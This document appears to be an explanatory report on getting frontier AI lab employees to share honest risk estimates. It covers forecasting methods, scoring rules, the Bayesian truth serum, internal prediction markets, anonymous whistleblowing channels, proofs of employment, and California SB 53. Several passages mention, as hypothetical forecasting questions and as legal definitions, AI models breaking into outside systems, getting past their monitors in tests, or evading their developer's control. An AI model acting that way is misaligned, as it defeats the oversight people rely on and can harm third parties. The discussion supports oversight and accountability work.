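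*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the form of the question. Experts state their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. Letting people choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it produces ranges that the organiser can't compare directly. A common remedy is to stretch or shrink them all to one level. If B is the best guess, L and U are the limits, C is the stated confidence and S is the standard level, the new limits are

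B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

An employee who expects 10 incidents and is 50 per cent confident that the number will fall between 5 and 20 would have an 80 per cent range of 2 to 26.

The procedure is slow. One model of ransomware attacks required each expert to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, also mentions a shortage of people who understand both AI development and a particular danger such as cybercrime. Frontier labs employ some of these people, which is a good reason to try the method there.

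The discussion is awkward for a lab because colleagues hear each other's views. A facilitator could circulate the written reasons without names, although people in a small team may still recognise the writer. The private first estimates are therefore worth keeping for comparison. If they varied widely but the second-round estimates cluster around a senior researcher's view, the group may have deferred to that person without learning anything.

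### The Brier score

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened and assigns a penalty. The Brier score squares the gap between the two:

penalty = (r − o)²

Here r is the reported probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r can expect a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The reported probability r affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. An honest report therefore gives the lowest expected penalty. Scoring rules with this property are called "proper". A rule that penalised the gap between report and outcome, rather than its square, would not be proper, because an employee who believed the probability was 15 per cent would minimise the expected penalty by reporting zero.

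But the Brier score penalises small lies only lightly. An employee who believes a risk is 15 per cent and reports 15 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.1275. Reporting 5 per cent raises it to 0.1375. If each point of penalty costs the employee $1,000, the lie costs $10 on average, which is trivial beside a career or unvested equity. To make the lie cost $10,000, the organiser would have to put $1 million at stake on every question.

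The lie also won't show up quickly in the employee's record. If the true probability is 15 per cent, the event will not happen 85 per cent of the time, and the false report will then score better than the honest one. The honest forecaster would have to answer about 200 unrelated questions before their expected lead reached twice its standard error.

Scoring therefore discourages carelessness better than it overcomes fear. An organiser would need to remove most of the fear by other means, such as letting employees forecast under pseudonyms that only an outside group can match to names, after which modest prizes might be enough.

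### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scoring rules "rely on observing the outcome", as *Collective Revelation* puts it, and nobody would be alive to observe human extinction. A forecast of extinction could be scored only if humanity survived, and the penalty would then be r², the square of the reported probability. Although the rule normally rewards honesty, employees who care about their score would do best to report zero, whatever they believe.

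Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can be scored, but a single outcome provides very little evidence about whose forecast was better. For example, one employee might give a 5 per cent chance of ten million deaths by 2032, and another 1 per cent. If the deaths don't occur by then, the first employee will have given that outcome a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.99, so it was only 1.04 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first.

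Organisers can instead ask about events that will be settled within months. For example, they can ask whether an outside company will report by 30 June that one of the lab's models entered its systems without permission, whether the next model will get past its monitor in more than 5 per cent of a standard set of tests, or whether safety work will delay the release by at least a month. With forecasts on many such questions, organisers can check whether events that an employee gives a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time. The risk analyst Roger Cooke used a similar idea in his elicitation method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows.

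Near-term questions can also be evidence about the larger danger. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that labs will fail to learn how to control advanced models in time. If they are going to fail, she puts the chance of a serious break-in this year at 60 per cent, and otherwise at 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a break-in should raise her 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 per cent

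and a quiet year should lower it to about 5 per cent. An organiser who collects these figures in advance can later check whether she changed her mind as much as her own reasoning required.

This works only if the near-term event is more likely in the dangerous case. A model might break into a company because somebody misconfigured a test, which could happen just as often at a lab that will solve the control problem. Warnings can also prevent the events they describe. If employees forecast a 40 per cent chance of a break-in and managers tighten security in response, a year without one makes good forecasters look alarmist.

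Insiders can influence some of the outcomes they forecast. For example, an engineer who has forecast a delay may be able to cause one. A lab could also keep an incident secret, so an outsider needs enough access to check whether it happened. And a forecast about an unreleased model's test results may itself reveal confidential information, which an NDA may prohibit.

### The Bayesian truth serum

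Prelec (2004) proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and people earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of a lab's employees say the risk of catastrophe is above 10 per cent, and every respondent had predicted that 15 per cent would say so. Each person who gave that answer scores ln(30/15), or 0.69. The other 70 per cent each score ln(70/85), or −0.19, because respondents had predicted that 85 per cent would answer as they did.

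To reward the truth, the method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose worried employees expect 40 per cent of their colleagues to be worried, calm employees expect 20 per cent, and both groups know this. A worried employee will reason that the calm majority is pulling the average prediction down to about 26 per cent, below the 40 per cent she considers right. She therefore expects "worried" to be surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, a calm employee expects "calm" to be surprisingly common.

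| Employee's real view | Share they expect to be worried | Expected score for answering "worried" | Expected score for answering "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40% | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Calm | 20% | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Both do better by telling the truth, even though the worried employee believes she is in the minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested this in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. They showed 133 people a list of 72 names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying or careless. The researchers told some participants that the top third by truth-serum score would earn $25, while the control group could win the same prize by chance. The serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers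 offered everyone an extra 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise.

### The psychologists' confessions

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum on a topic closer to the risks lab employees face. In an experiment published in 2012, they emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States an anonymous survey asking which of ten questionable research practices they had ever engaged in, and 2,155 replied. The researchers told one group that they would give more to a charity of the respondent's choice the more truthful the answers were, as measured by the serum. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

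The promise made little difference to admissions of common practices. About 63 per cent of the control group and 67 per cent of the serum group admitted failing to report everything they measured in a study. The promise had more effect on admissions of practices that respondents found harder to defend. Admissions of stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6 per cent in the control group to 22.5 per cent in the serum group, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted rose from 27 to 35 per cent. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, although a difference that small could be chance.

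One would expect this pattern if the serum reduced lying, since people have most reason to lie about their worst conduct. But the researchers had no record of what the psychologists had actually done. They also didn't explain the formula to the psychologists, but only told them that it rewarded truthful answers and gave them a link to the journal article about it. Some of the effect may have come from the psychologists' belief that a formula could detect lies, and engineers who study the formula might be less convinced.

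### Why a close-knit lab is a hard case

The proof that people do best by answering honestly assumes that they start with the same beliefs about the group and then adjust them toward their own opinion. It also assumes a sample so large that no single answer matters. Weaver and Prelec doubted that either assumption would hold exactly in a real survey, but the method still worked in their experiments.

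A safety team of ten violates both assumptions. One person's answer moves the team's result by ten percentage points, and colleagues who talk regularly already know roughly what the others think. If everyone predicts the correct share, no answer is more common than predicted, so honest and dishonest answers all score zero.

Worse, the serum's adjustment can reward lying. Worried employees may think worry is rarer among their colleagues than calm employees do. If the worried predict that 20 per cent of staff will say they are worried, and the calm predict 40 per cent, each group expects its own honest answer to be less common than the average prediction, and so expects to score better by lying.

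Employees could also all agree to answer "calm" and to predict that everyone else will, in which case they would all score zero. Honest employees would also average zero, because the full scoring system is zero-sum. Employees therefore lose nothing as a group by hiding their views, and none of them has to worry about a leak.

Cvitanic (2023) describes a successor called choice matching. Part of a respondent's reward depends on how well they predicted the full group's answers, and part on how well others who gave the same answer as them predicted those answers. Respondents should want to give the same answer as the best predictors, whom they will normally expect to be the people who share their real view. Choice matching is simpler to explain, but Cvitanic still lists the assumption that respondents start with the same beliefs among its most controversial.

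### Asking about colleagues

The predictions that the serum requires are useful in themselves, because an employee who is afraid to say "I think this is reckless" may be willing to say "about half my team thinks this is reckless". Jacob Coxon's claim that senior staff soften their phrasing in the press was an informal report of this kind.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked the psychologists they surveyed to estimate how many colleagues had engaged in each practice, and how many of those would admit it. The second estimate can be used to correct for under-reporting. If 12 per cent of employees say they are worried, and staff think on average that 40 per cent of worried colleagues would admit it, the implied share of worried employees is 12/0.4, or 30 per cent. If staff think only 20 per cent would admit it, the implied share is 60 per cent. The result depends heavily on this guess, and for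 a few practices the psychologists' answers implied that slightly more than 100 per cent of them had engaged in the practice.

People also tend to assume that others resemble them. Weaver and Prelec mention a classic experiment in which students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign thought more of their fellow students would agree than those who refused did. At a lab, employees can report only what colleagues reveal, so if everyone is hiding concern, everyone will underestimate it. A few outspoken people may also be counted many times, since 200 employees who each know one worried colleague may all know the same person.

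Still, a mismatch between answers and predictions can show that staff have misjudged their colleagues' views. If 30 per cent of staff say they are worried but the average prediction was 15 per cent, worry is more common than staff expected. Publishing that result could make it easier for worried employees to speak.

### Prediction markets inside companies

An internal prediction market lets employees bet on company events. A share might pay $1 if a product launches on time and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 35 cents implies a 35 per cent chance. Traders profit by correcting prices that are too high, which gives them a reason to reveal bad news.

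*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Google's markets covered more than 60 per cent of the company's quarterly goals between 2005 and 2007. Any employee could trade for a share of a $10,000 quarterly prize pot, and 1,465 did. The market forecasts had smaller squared errors than the forecasts of the companies' own experts. The errors were about a quarter smaller at Google and at Ford, though the difference at Ford could be chance.

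At one Google meeting, a senior executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters to fill an important post. The executive noted that traders had predicted this, then joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans and filled the post that quarter.

But Google's prices were too optimistic overall. The bias was strongest in bets on whether projects would finish on time, where shares in the good outcome cost roughly 24 cents too much per dollar of payout, after adjustment for another pricing bias. People working on a project, their friends, and new recruits were more likely than other traders to bet on its success. Optimism also rose with Google's share price. Experienced engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but had less at stake in any one project, tended to bet against the optimists and earn more, so the people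 closest to a project were not the best guides to it. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period.

A frontier lab could run prediction markets on security incidents, failed tests and delays, but not a useful one on extinction, because people who bet on it couldn't collect if they were right. Employees would also need to trust whoever could see their trades. The traders may not represent the staff as a whole. Cowgill and colleagues found that traders at Google were disproportionately engineers and other quantitative employees.

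Managers may not want the answers either. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four cases at different companies in which senior management shut down or limited a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of these projects became a well-known debacle. Besides wanting to avoid embarrassment, executives may have had a legal motive, because a market that predicts the failure of an important project can create inside information that affects who may trade the company's stock. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. A lab with publicly traded shares would face the same problem with a market on whether its next model is safe to release.

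### Are honest insiders accurate?

Insiders know more than anyone else about unreleased models and internal failures, which should help them most with questions about the next few months. On longer-range questions, their answers may depend more on how they came to work at a lab than on what they see there.

People who think advanced AI is impossible or decades away have little reason to join a frontier lab, and people who think it will kill everyone may refuse to. Views also differ by job within the field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The 10 safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the 18 industry professionals 3.57. The gap is large, although both groups were small, only 10 per cent of the people Field contacted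 replied, and most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety theory. They might worry more if they learned more, or people who find the basic arguments unconvincing may not go on to study the details. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a lab that finds its safety team more worried than its product team.

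Once people have the job, it gives them reasons to hold convenient beliefs. An engineer with millions of dollars in equity may prefer to think the product is safe, and a safety researcher may prefer to think the problem is important. Believing in rapid progress suits both, because rapid progress would make the company more valuable and safety work more urgent.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice because they look like agreement. In Google's markets, people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, as Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) reported in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

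n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred employees are worth about two. Surveying another thousand people from the same offices would barely help, whereas a few well-informed people from elsewhere could help a lot.

### What the recent record shows

People close to the labs have predicted the speed of AI progress well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public expected far too little progress. AI experts also expected too little, but their forecasts were closer. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months.

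Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

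Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, erred in the other direction when he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. The scenario was still closer than forecasts of little change.

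This is the record of company leaders, not ordinary lab employees. Leaders make their predictions in public, often while raising money, and can direct thousands of people towards making them come true. They also predicted acceleration during a period when progress accelerated, and the same predictions would have looked like poor judgement if progress had stalled.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

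Suppose two employees both gave AI a 90 per cent chance of matching the best human researchers by 2030, and it does. One had put the chance that such systems would cause a catastrophe at 2 per cent, and the other at 40 per cent. Before 2030, their overall estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from systems reaching that level by then were therefore 1.8 and 36 per cent. Their capability forecasts were equally accurate, so those forecasts give an outsider no reason to prefer either employee's estimate of the risk.

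Capability forecasters can extend a trend and see within months whether they were right. Forecasters of catastrophe have no series of past AI catastrophes to learn from, and their estimates depend on whether alignment methods work, how well other people defend themselves, what governments do and whether anyone notices a problem in time.

Todd's review contains a milder example of the same gap. Most forecasters badly underestimated what AI would be able to do by late 2026, but they correctly expected that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Predicting the economic effects therefore required more than knowing how capable the systems would become.

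The record justifies taking insiders seriously when they say that a capability is coming soon. Someone who estimated the danger as low because they thought advanced AI was decades away should probably raise their estimate. An organiser can ask employees to state separately how likely the capability is by a given date, how likely control is to fail if it arrives, and how likely that failure is to become a catastrophe. Outsiders can soon check the first number. Tests and incidents provide evidence about the second. On the third, an employee at a frontier lab may know no more than an expert in pandemics, power grids or war.

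## Anonymous channels for detailed disclosures

Risk estimates leave out the evidence behind them, which NDAs usually cover. Employees who want to share that evidence often look for a way to do so anonymously.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab discovers that colleagues ran a dangerous test with the model's monitor switched off and that the company's published safety report doesn't mention it. The engineer doesn't know whether experts would consider this serious or who should hear about it.

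### Getting advice first

AIWI, the nonprofit that surveys lab staff, runs *Third Opinion*, a service for people with this kind of doubt. The engineer can use it to ask independent experts questions such as "When should a lab disclose that it tested a model without monitoring?" without revealing anything confidential.

The engineer opens a form over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI stores no email addresses, so the engineer has to keep checking for replies. On an anonymous call with the camera off, AIWI's staff help clarify the question and choose experts. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Answers can take weeks, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

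At this point the experts know only the question. AIWI has also heard the engineer's voice and knows what type of organisation the engineer works for, so that it can avoid experts with ties to that organisation. The lab knows nothing unless somebody recognises the question, so AIWI asks users to imagine a well-informed teammate reading it. Questions worded this cautiously may get vaguer answers, since experts can't judge how reckless the test was without knowing what the model could do.

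If the answers are worrying, AIWI can introduce the engineer to a support organisation that can hear the confidential details under legal privilege.

### Reporting inside the lab

The engineer could then use the lab's own hotline. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 to take anonymous spoken and written reports. The Compliance team manages it and can send questions to anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

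OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. Compliance discusses them with subject experts and can take them to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board, but it does not formally investigate them. The goal is to check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, so Compliance can close a report by concluding that they did. That may satisfy an employee who lacked context, but not one who thinks those decision makers were reckless.

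The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct that staff should report. Compliance may therefore receive both an engineer's safety concern and a colleague's suspicion that the same engineer talks to journalists.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but the policy still described no appeal process and did not explain how independent Compliance was from executives. A promise to ask for consent before sharing a reporter's identity appeared only in the appendix for EU countries.

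Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees report through an outside platform, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if the report concerns that officer. Kaplan and the president are both co-founders, so an engineer with a complaint about the company's leadership might hesitate. Employees can reach the reporting form from a personal device and can still reach it after they leave.

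Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports that California now requires certain AI companies to set up anonymous channels. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave four of eight AI companies full marks for anonymous two-way reporting and gave three no marks.

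Nobody outside the labs can tell how well these hotlines work. AIWI compared the main companies and found none that published figures on usage or outcomes, although Anthropic had informally shared some usage information in a review with METR. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because staff might send few reports either when little is wrong or when they don't trust the hotline.

### Journalists and regulators

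Many news organisations accept documents through SecureDrop, free software that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. Each newsroom runs its own server. A source connects over Tor, uploads files and receives a codename to check for replies. Journalists open the files on a computer with no internet connection.

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is easier to use and lets a source hide their phone number behind a username. But even if the messages disappear, a chat can still show whom an employee contacted, as in the reported check of the dismissed OpenAI employees' phones.

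Journalists can publish a disclosure and ask the company about it, but they can't force the company to answer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, Business Insider obtained internal documents and Slack messages about xAI's "Project Skippy". xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to train its model, Grok, and some were worried about how the company might use the videos.

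The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. They can attach documents to their reports and answer questions through a secure inbox. Members of the public have to use a separate complaints tool, which requires them to give their name.

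Three designated officials receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). An engineer in California can use the tool too. AIWI, which advised on drafting the tool's policies, thought the safeguards promising but could not verify them in practice. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), officials should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether they can handle the case, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

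Usage figures are scarce here as well. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement* gives a figure of 20 reports in 2024 for the Commission's similar tool for digital markets, but no figure for the AI Act tool. The article is a weak source because it comes from a certification vendor.

| Channel | Who reads the report | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Third Opinion* | AIWI, then the chosen experts | Advise, and refer the insider to legal help | They don't see the confidential facts |
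| OpenAI's Integrity Line | The Compliance team | Take a safety concern to executives or a board committee | No formal investigation of safety concerns |
| Anthropic's form | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Deal with a breach of the scaling policy | Covers only that policy |
| SecureDrop or Signal | Journalists | Question the company and publish | They can't demand records |
| AI Office tool | Three designated officials | Investigate and enforce the AI Act | They can enforce only EU law |

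The best choice depends on what remedy the engineer wants. The lab can restart the monitor the same day, but a regulator is better placed to find out why the safety report left the test out.

### Making contact

Merely visiting a whistleblowing site from work can expose a source. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) proposed AdLeaks, a system in which advertisements on ordinary websites would make every visitor's browser send an encrypted blank message. A real disclosure would then look like everyone else's traffic.

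Tor hides which site the engineer visits, but an office network may still record that somebody used Tor. If only two employees used it in the week of a leak, the company has two suspects. AIWI therefore suggests connecting from a personal device on a public network that the person doesn't regularly use.

### Proving employment without a name

A recipient has little reason to act on a report from somebody who may never have worked at the lab, but every proof the engineer offers shortens the list of people who could have sent it. A work email address narrows the list to the lab's whole staff, say 5,000 people. Suppose the engineer adds that they work on evaluations (4 per cent of staff), joined this year (20 per cent) and live in London (10 per cent). If these facts are unrelated, the number of employees who fit is about

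5,000 × 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4

Ideally, the engineer would prove only that they are one of the 5,000. The usual check is an email to a work address, which can leave a record with the employer.

One cryptographic alternative is a group signature, which any member of a group can use to sign a message. Readers can verify that a member signed it but not which one. *Security and Privacy on Blockchain* (2019) explains that a group manager can reveal the signer in a dispute. If the lab managed the group, it could therefore identify an employee who signed. Another alternative, a ring signature, has no manager. The signer combines their own private key with other people's public keys, and those people don't have to agree to it or even know about it.

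*Crypto-Book* (2014) applied ring signatures to Facebook accounts and suggested using them for a "credible leak". In its example, a user hides among Brad Pitt, Barack Obama and Tiger Woods. Readers of a leak from an AI lab would soon rule out the celebrities, so an engineer there would need the public keys of many colleagues who could plausibly have written the message.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, describes an app that uses one to prove that the writer of a post has a work email address:

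1. The employee signs in with a work Google account, and the app adds a code calculated from the text of the message, called a hash.
2. Google returns a signed token that contains the employee's name, email address and the hash.
3. The employee's browser creates a proof that Google signed a token with this hash and an address at the company's domain.
4. The app publishes the message with the domain and the proof, while the name and full address stay on the employee's device.

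Other users can check the proof but can't learn the poster's name. Google might be able to, because it signed a token containing a hash that is now public. If it kept a record of the hash, it could match the post to an account. Google is also the employer of staff at Google DeepMind. Company administrators can also often see which outside apps employees have signed in to with their work accounts.

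Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built three other prototypes with Psst, a nonprofit that supports tech industry whistleblowers. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp explains how they work.

| Proof | What the employee does | What it leaves exposed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Contacts Psst from the office through a relay, so that the traffic appears to go to a popular website | Visitors and others on the network can pass the check |
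| LinkedIn | Uses a browser extension to prove that LinkedIn has verified their work address, with the name hidden | Former employees can pass if they verified the address before leaving |
| Signed email | Sends a randomly generated grocery list from work to a personal account, then uploads the email so that Psst can check the mail server's signature | The employer's server may keep a copy of the list and the time |

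The grocery list looks harmless in a mailbox, but an employer who later obtained Psst's copy could search its own server for the same list. A recruiter could also pass any of these checks, because none proves that the sender knew about the test.

Some designers want to be able to unmask reporters who lie. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) describes a system that protects reporters' identities but can trace malicious reporters. Tracing may discourage false reports, but honest employees would have to trust whoever decides what counts as malicious.

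### How companies identify sources

Even a perfect proof of employment doesn't protect an anonymous writer if the details in the message identify them. For example, if only six people knew that the monitor was off, the company will investigate those six first.

AI can speed up the search for the source of a disclosure. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises an account in The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. In that account, OpenAI's security team gives the text of news articles about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The software finds files and conversations with the same information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

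Writing style can also help identify an employee. AIWI recommends rewriting questions with an AI model that runs on the user's own computer, because a lab could keep records of text that an employee pastes into its chatbot. Even after rewriting, facts that only a few people know could still identify the employee.

Copies of a document can also differ in ways that readers don't notice. If a company puts either one or two spaces in each of ten gaps between sentences, it can send out 1,024 distinguishable versions of the same email. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker this way. Summarising a document is therefore safer for the source than publishing a copy, but gives readers less to check.

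The case of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, shows how such clues combine. In 2017 Winner printed a classified report on Russian election hacking and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. A reporter gave the government a copy to verify it, and officials noticed creases, which suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed it, and only Winner had emailed the news site from a work computer. Those emails were about a podcast. Winner received a prison sentence of more than five years.

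A journalist who checks the engineer's story with the lab could expose the engineer in the same way. The journalist can reduce this risk by describing the claim instead of sending the document, or by asking about several tests at once.

### Checking the story

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a developer at a food delivery company accused the company of using a "desperation score" to manipulate drivers' pay. The post received more than 87,000 upvotes, according to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*. The user supported the accusation with what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page internal document.

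In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton recalls asking the supposed whistleblower whether any current or former colleagues could help explain the document. The reply was "Not really." Newton found that AI had generated the badge and the document. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets had already lent the story credibility.

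Stronger proofs of employment are more useful now that anyone can forge a badge in seconds. Suppose one in ten people who contact a journalist claiming to work at an AI lab really do. If 95 per cent of the real employees and 20 per cent of the impostors can show a convincing badge, someone who shows one has only a 35 per cent chance of being genuine. If the journalist instead requires a cryptographic proof, which half of the real employees and one in a thousand impostors can supply, someone who supplies it has a 98 per cent chance of being genuine, but the journalist loses half of the real sources.

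Real employees can also be mistaken. The engineer may not know that a second monitor was running, or may have heard about the test from a colleague who misunderstood it. A secure inbox lets the recipient ask whether the engineer saw the settings personally, when the test took place and which records would confirm it. Each answer makes the account easier to check but may also narrow the list of people who could have sent it.

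It is hard to say whether anonymous reports are less reliable than named ones. Data from company hotlines in other industries, including those NAVEX runs, generally show that investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports, but an unconfirmed report can still be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 named reports and 60 of 100 anonymous reports are true. Investigators might confirm 50 of the named reports but only 35 of the anonymous ones, because some anonymous reporters never log back in to answer questions. People may also prefer anonymity when they accuse somebody powerful, and such accusations can be harder to prove. Without outcome figures from AI labs, nobody can compare even the confirmation rates there.

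A second witness helps, but two employees who have seen the same thing may not know about each other. Psst's prototype encrypts each report and splits it between several independent servers. When enough reports arrive about the same company and type of problem, the servers release the pieces and the recipient can read all the matching reports. As with a conditional pledge, nobody has to be the first to disclose.

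Categories are difficult to choose. Under the label "AI safety", the engineer's report about the monitor might be matched with a complaint about a chatbot's medical advice, but under a narrower label it might never be matched. Nobody would read it without a match, however urgent the danger. The system also has to stop one person from submitting two reports to create a false match, which is difficult if it has no information about who submitted them.

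### Why reports can't replace a survey

A few people with specific evidence can have a large effect, even if regulators don't know how many of their colleagues agree. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects six named cases and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and other large technology companies. In one case, an insider's reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles.

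A count of reports, like a count of public warnings, is weak evidence of what a workforce believes. Twenty anonymous reports in a year could come from twenty witnesses to one incident or from a single persistent employee.

A confirmed report can still make a later survey more informative. Once the unmonitored test is public, an organiser could ask all the lab's employees whether they have seen others like it.

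## What the law protects, and to whom an insider may speak

Suppose an employee of a frontier lab in California says, "I think there is a 15 per cent chance that our next model causes a catastrophe." The remark reveals nothing confidential, so it probably breaches no NDA. But the lab may still be able to dismiss the employee for it. Most employment in California is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment does not protect the employee, because it restrains the government, not private companies. The employee is protected only if a specific law covers them, what they said and the person they told.

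### Telling a manager

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's main AI safety law, took effect in January 2026. It bans frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports that a catastrophic risk from the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A report made inside the lab is protected only if it goes to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

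Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who runs dangerous-capability tests should qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices is not property damage. The definition has no minimum probability, so a 15 per cent chance could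 qualify.

The word "specific" is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 protects disclosing information that gives reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, and a bare percentage contains very little information. The employee would have a stronger claim to protection if they said, "The model got past its monitor in 8 of 100 tests, we plan to release it without a fix, and I think there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe." The added evidence makes the remark safer to make to a manager or regulator but riskier to make to anyone else. Saying it to a journalist, for example, would probably breach an NDA.

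Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter test, so an honest employee with thin evidence may be protected only by anonymity.

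An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. It can also make the lab pay a successful employee's legal fees.

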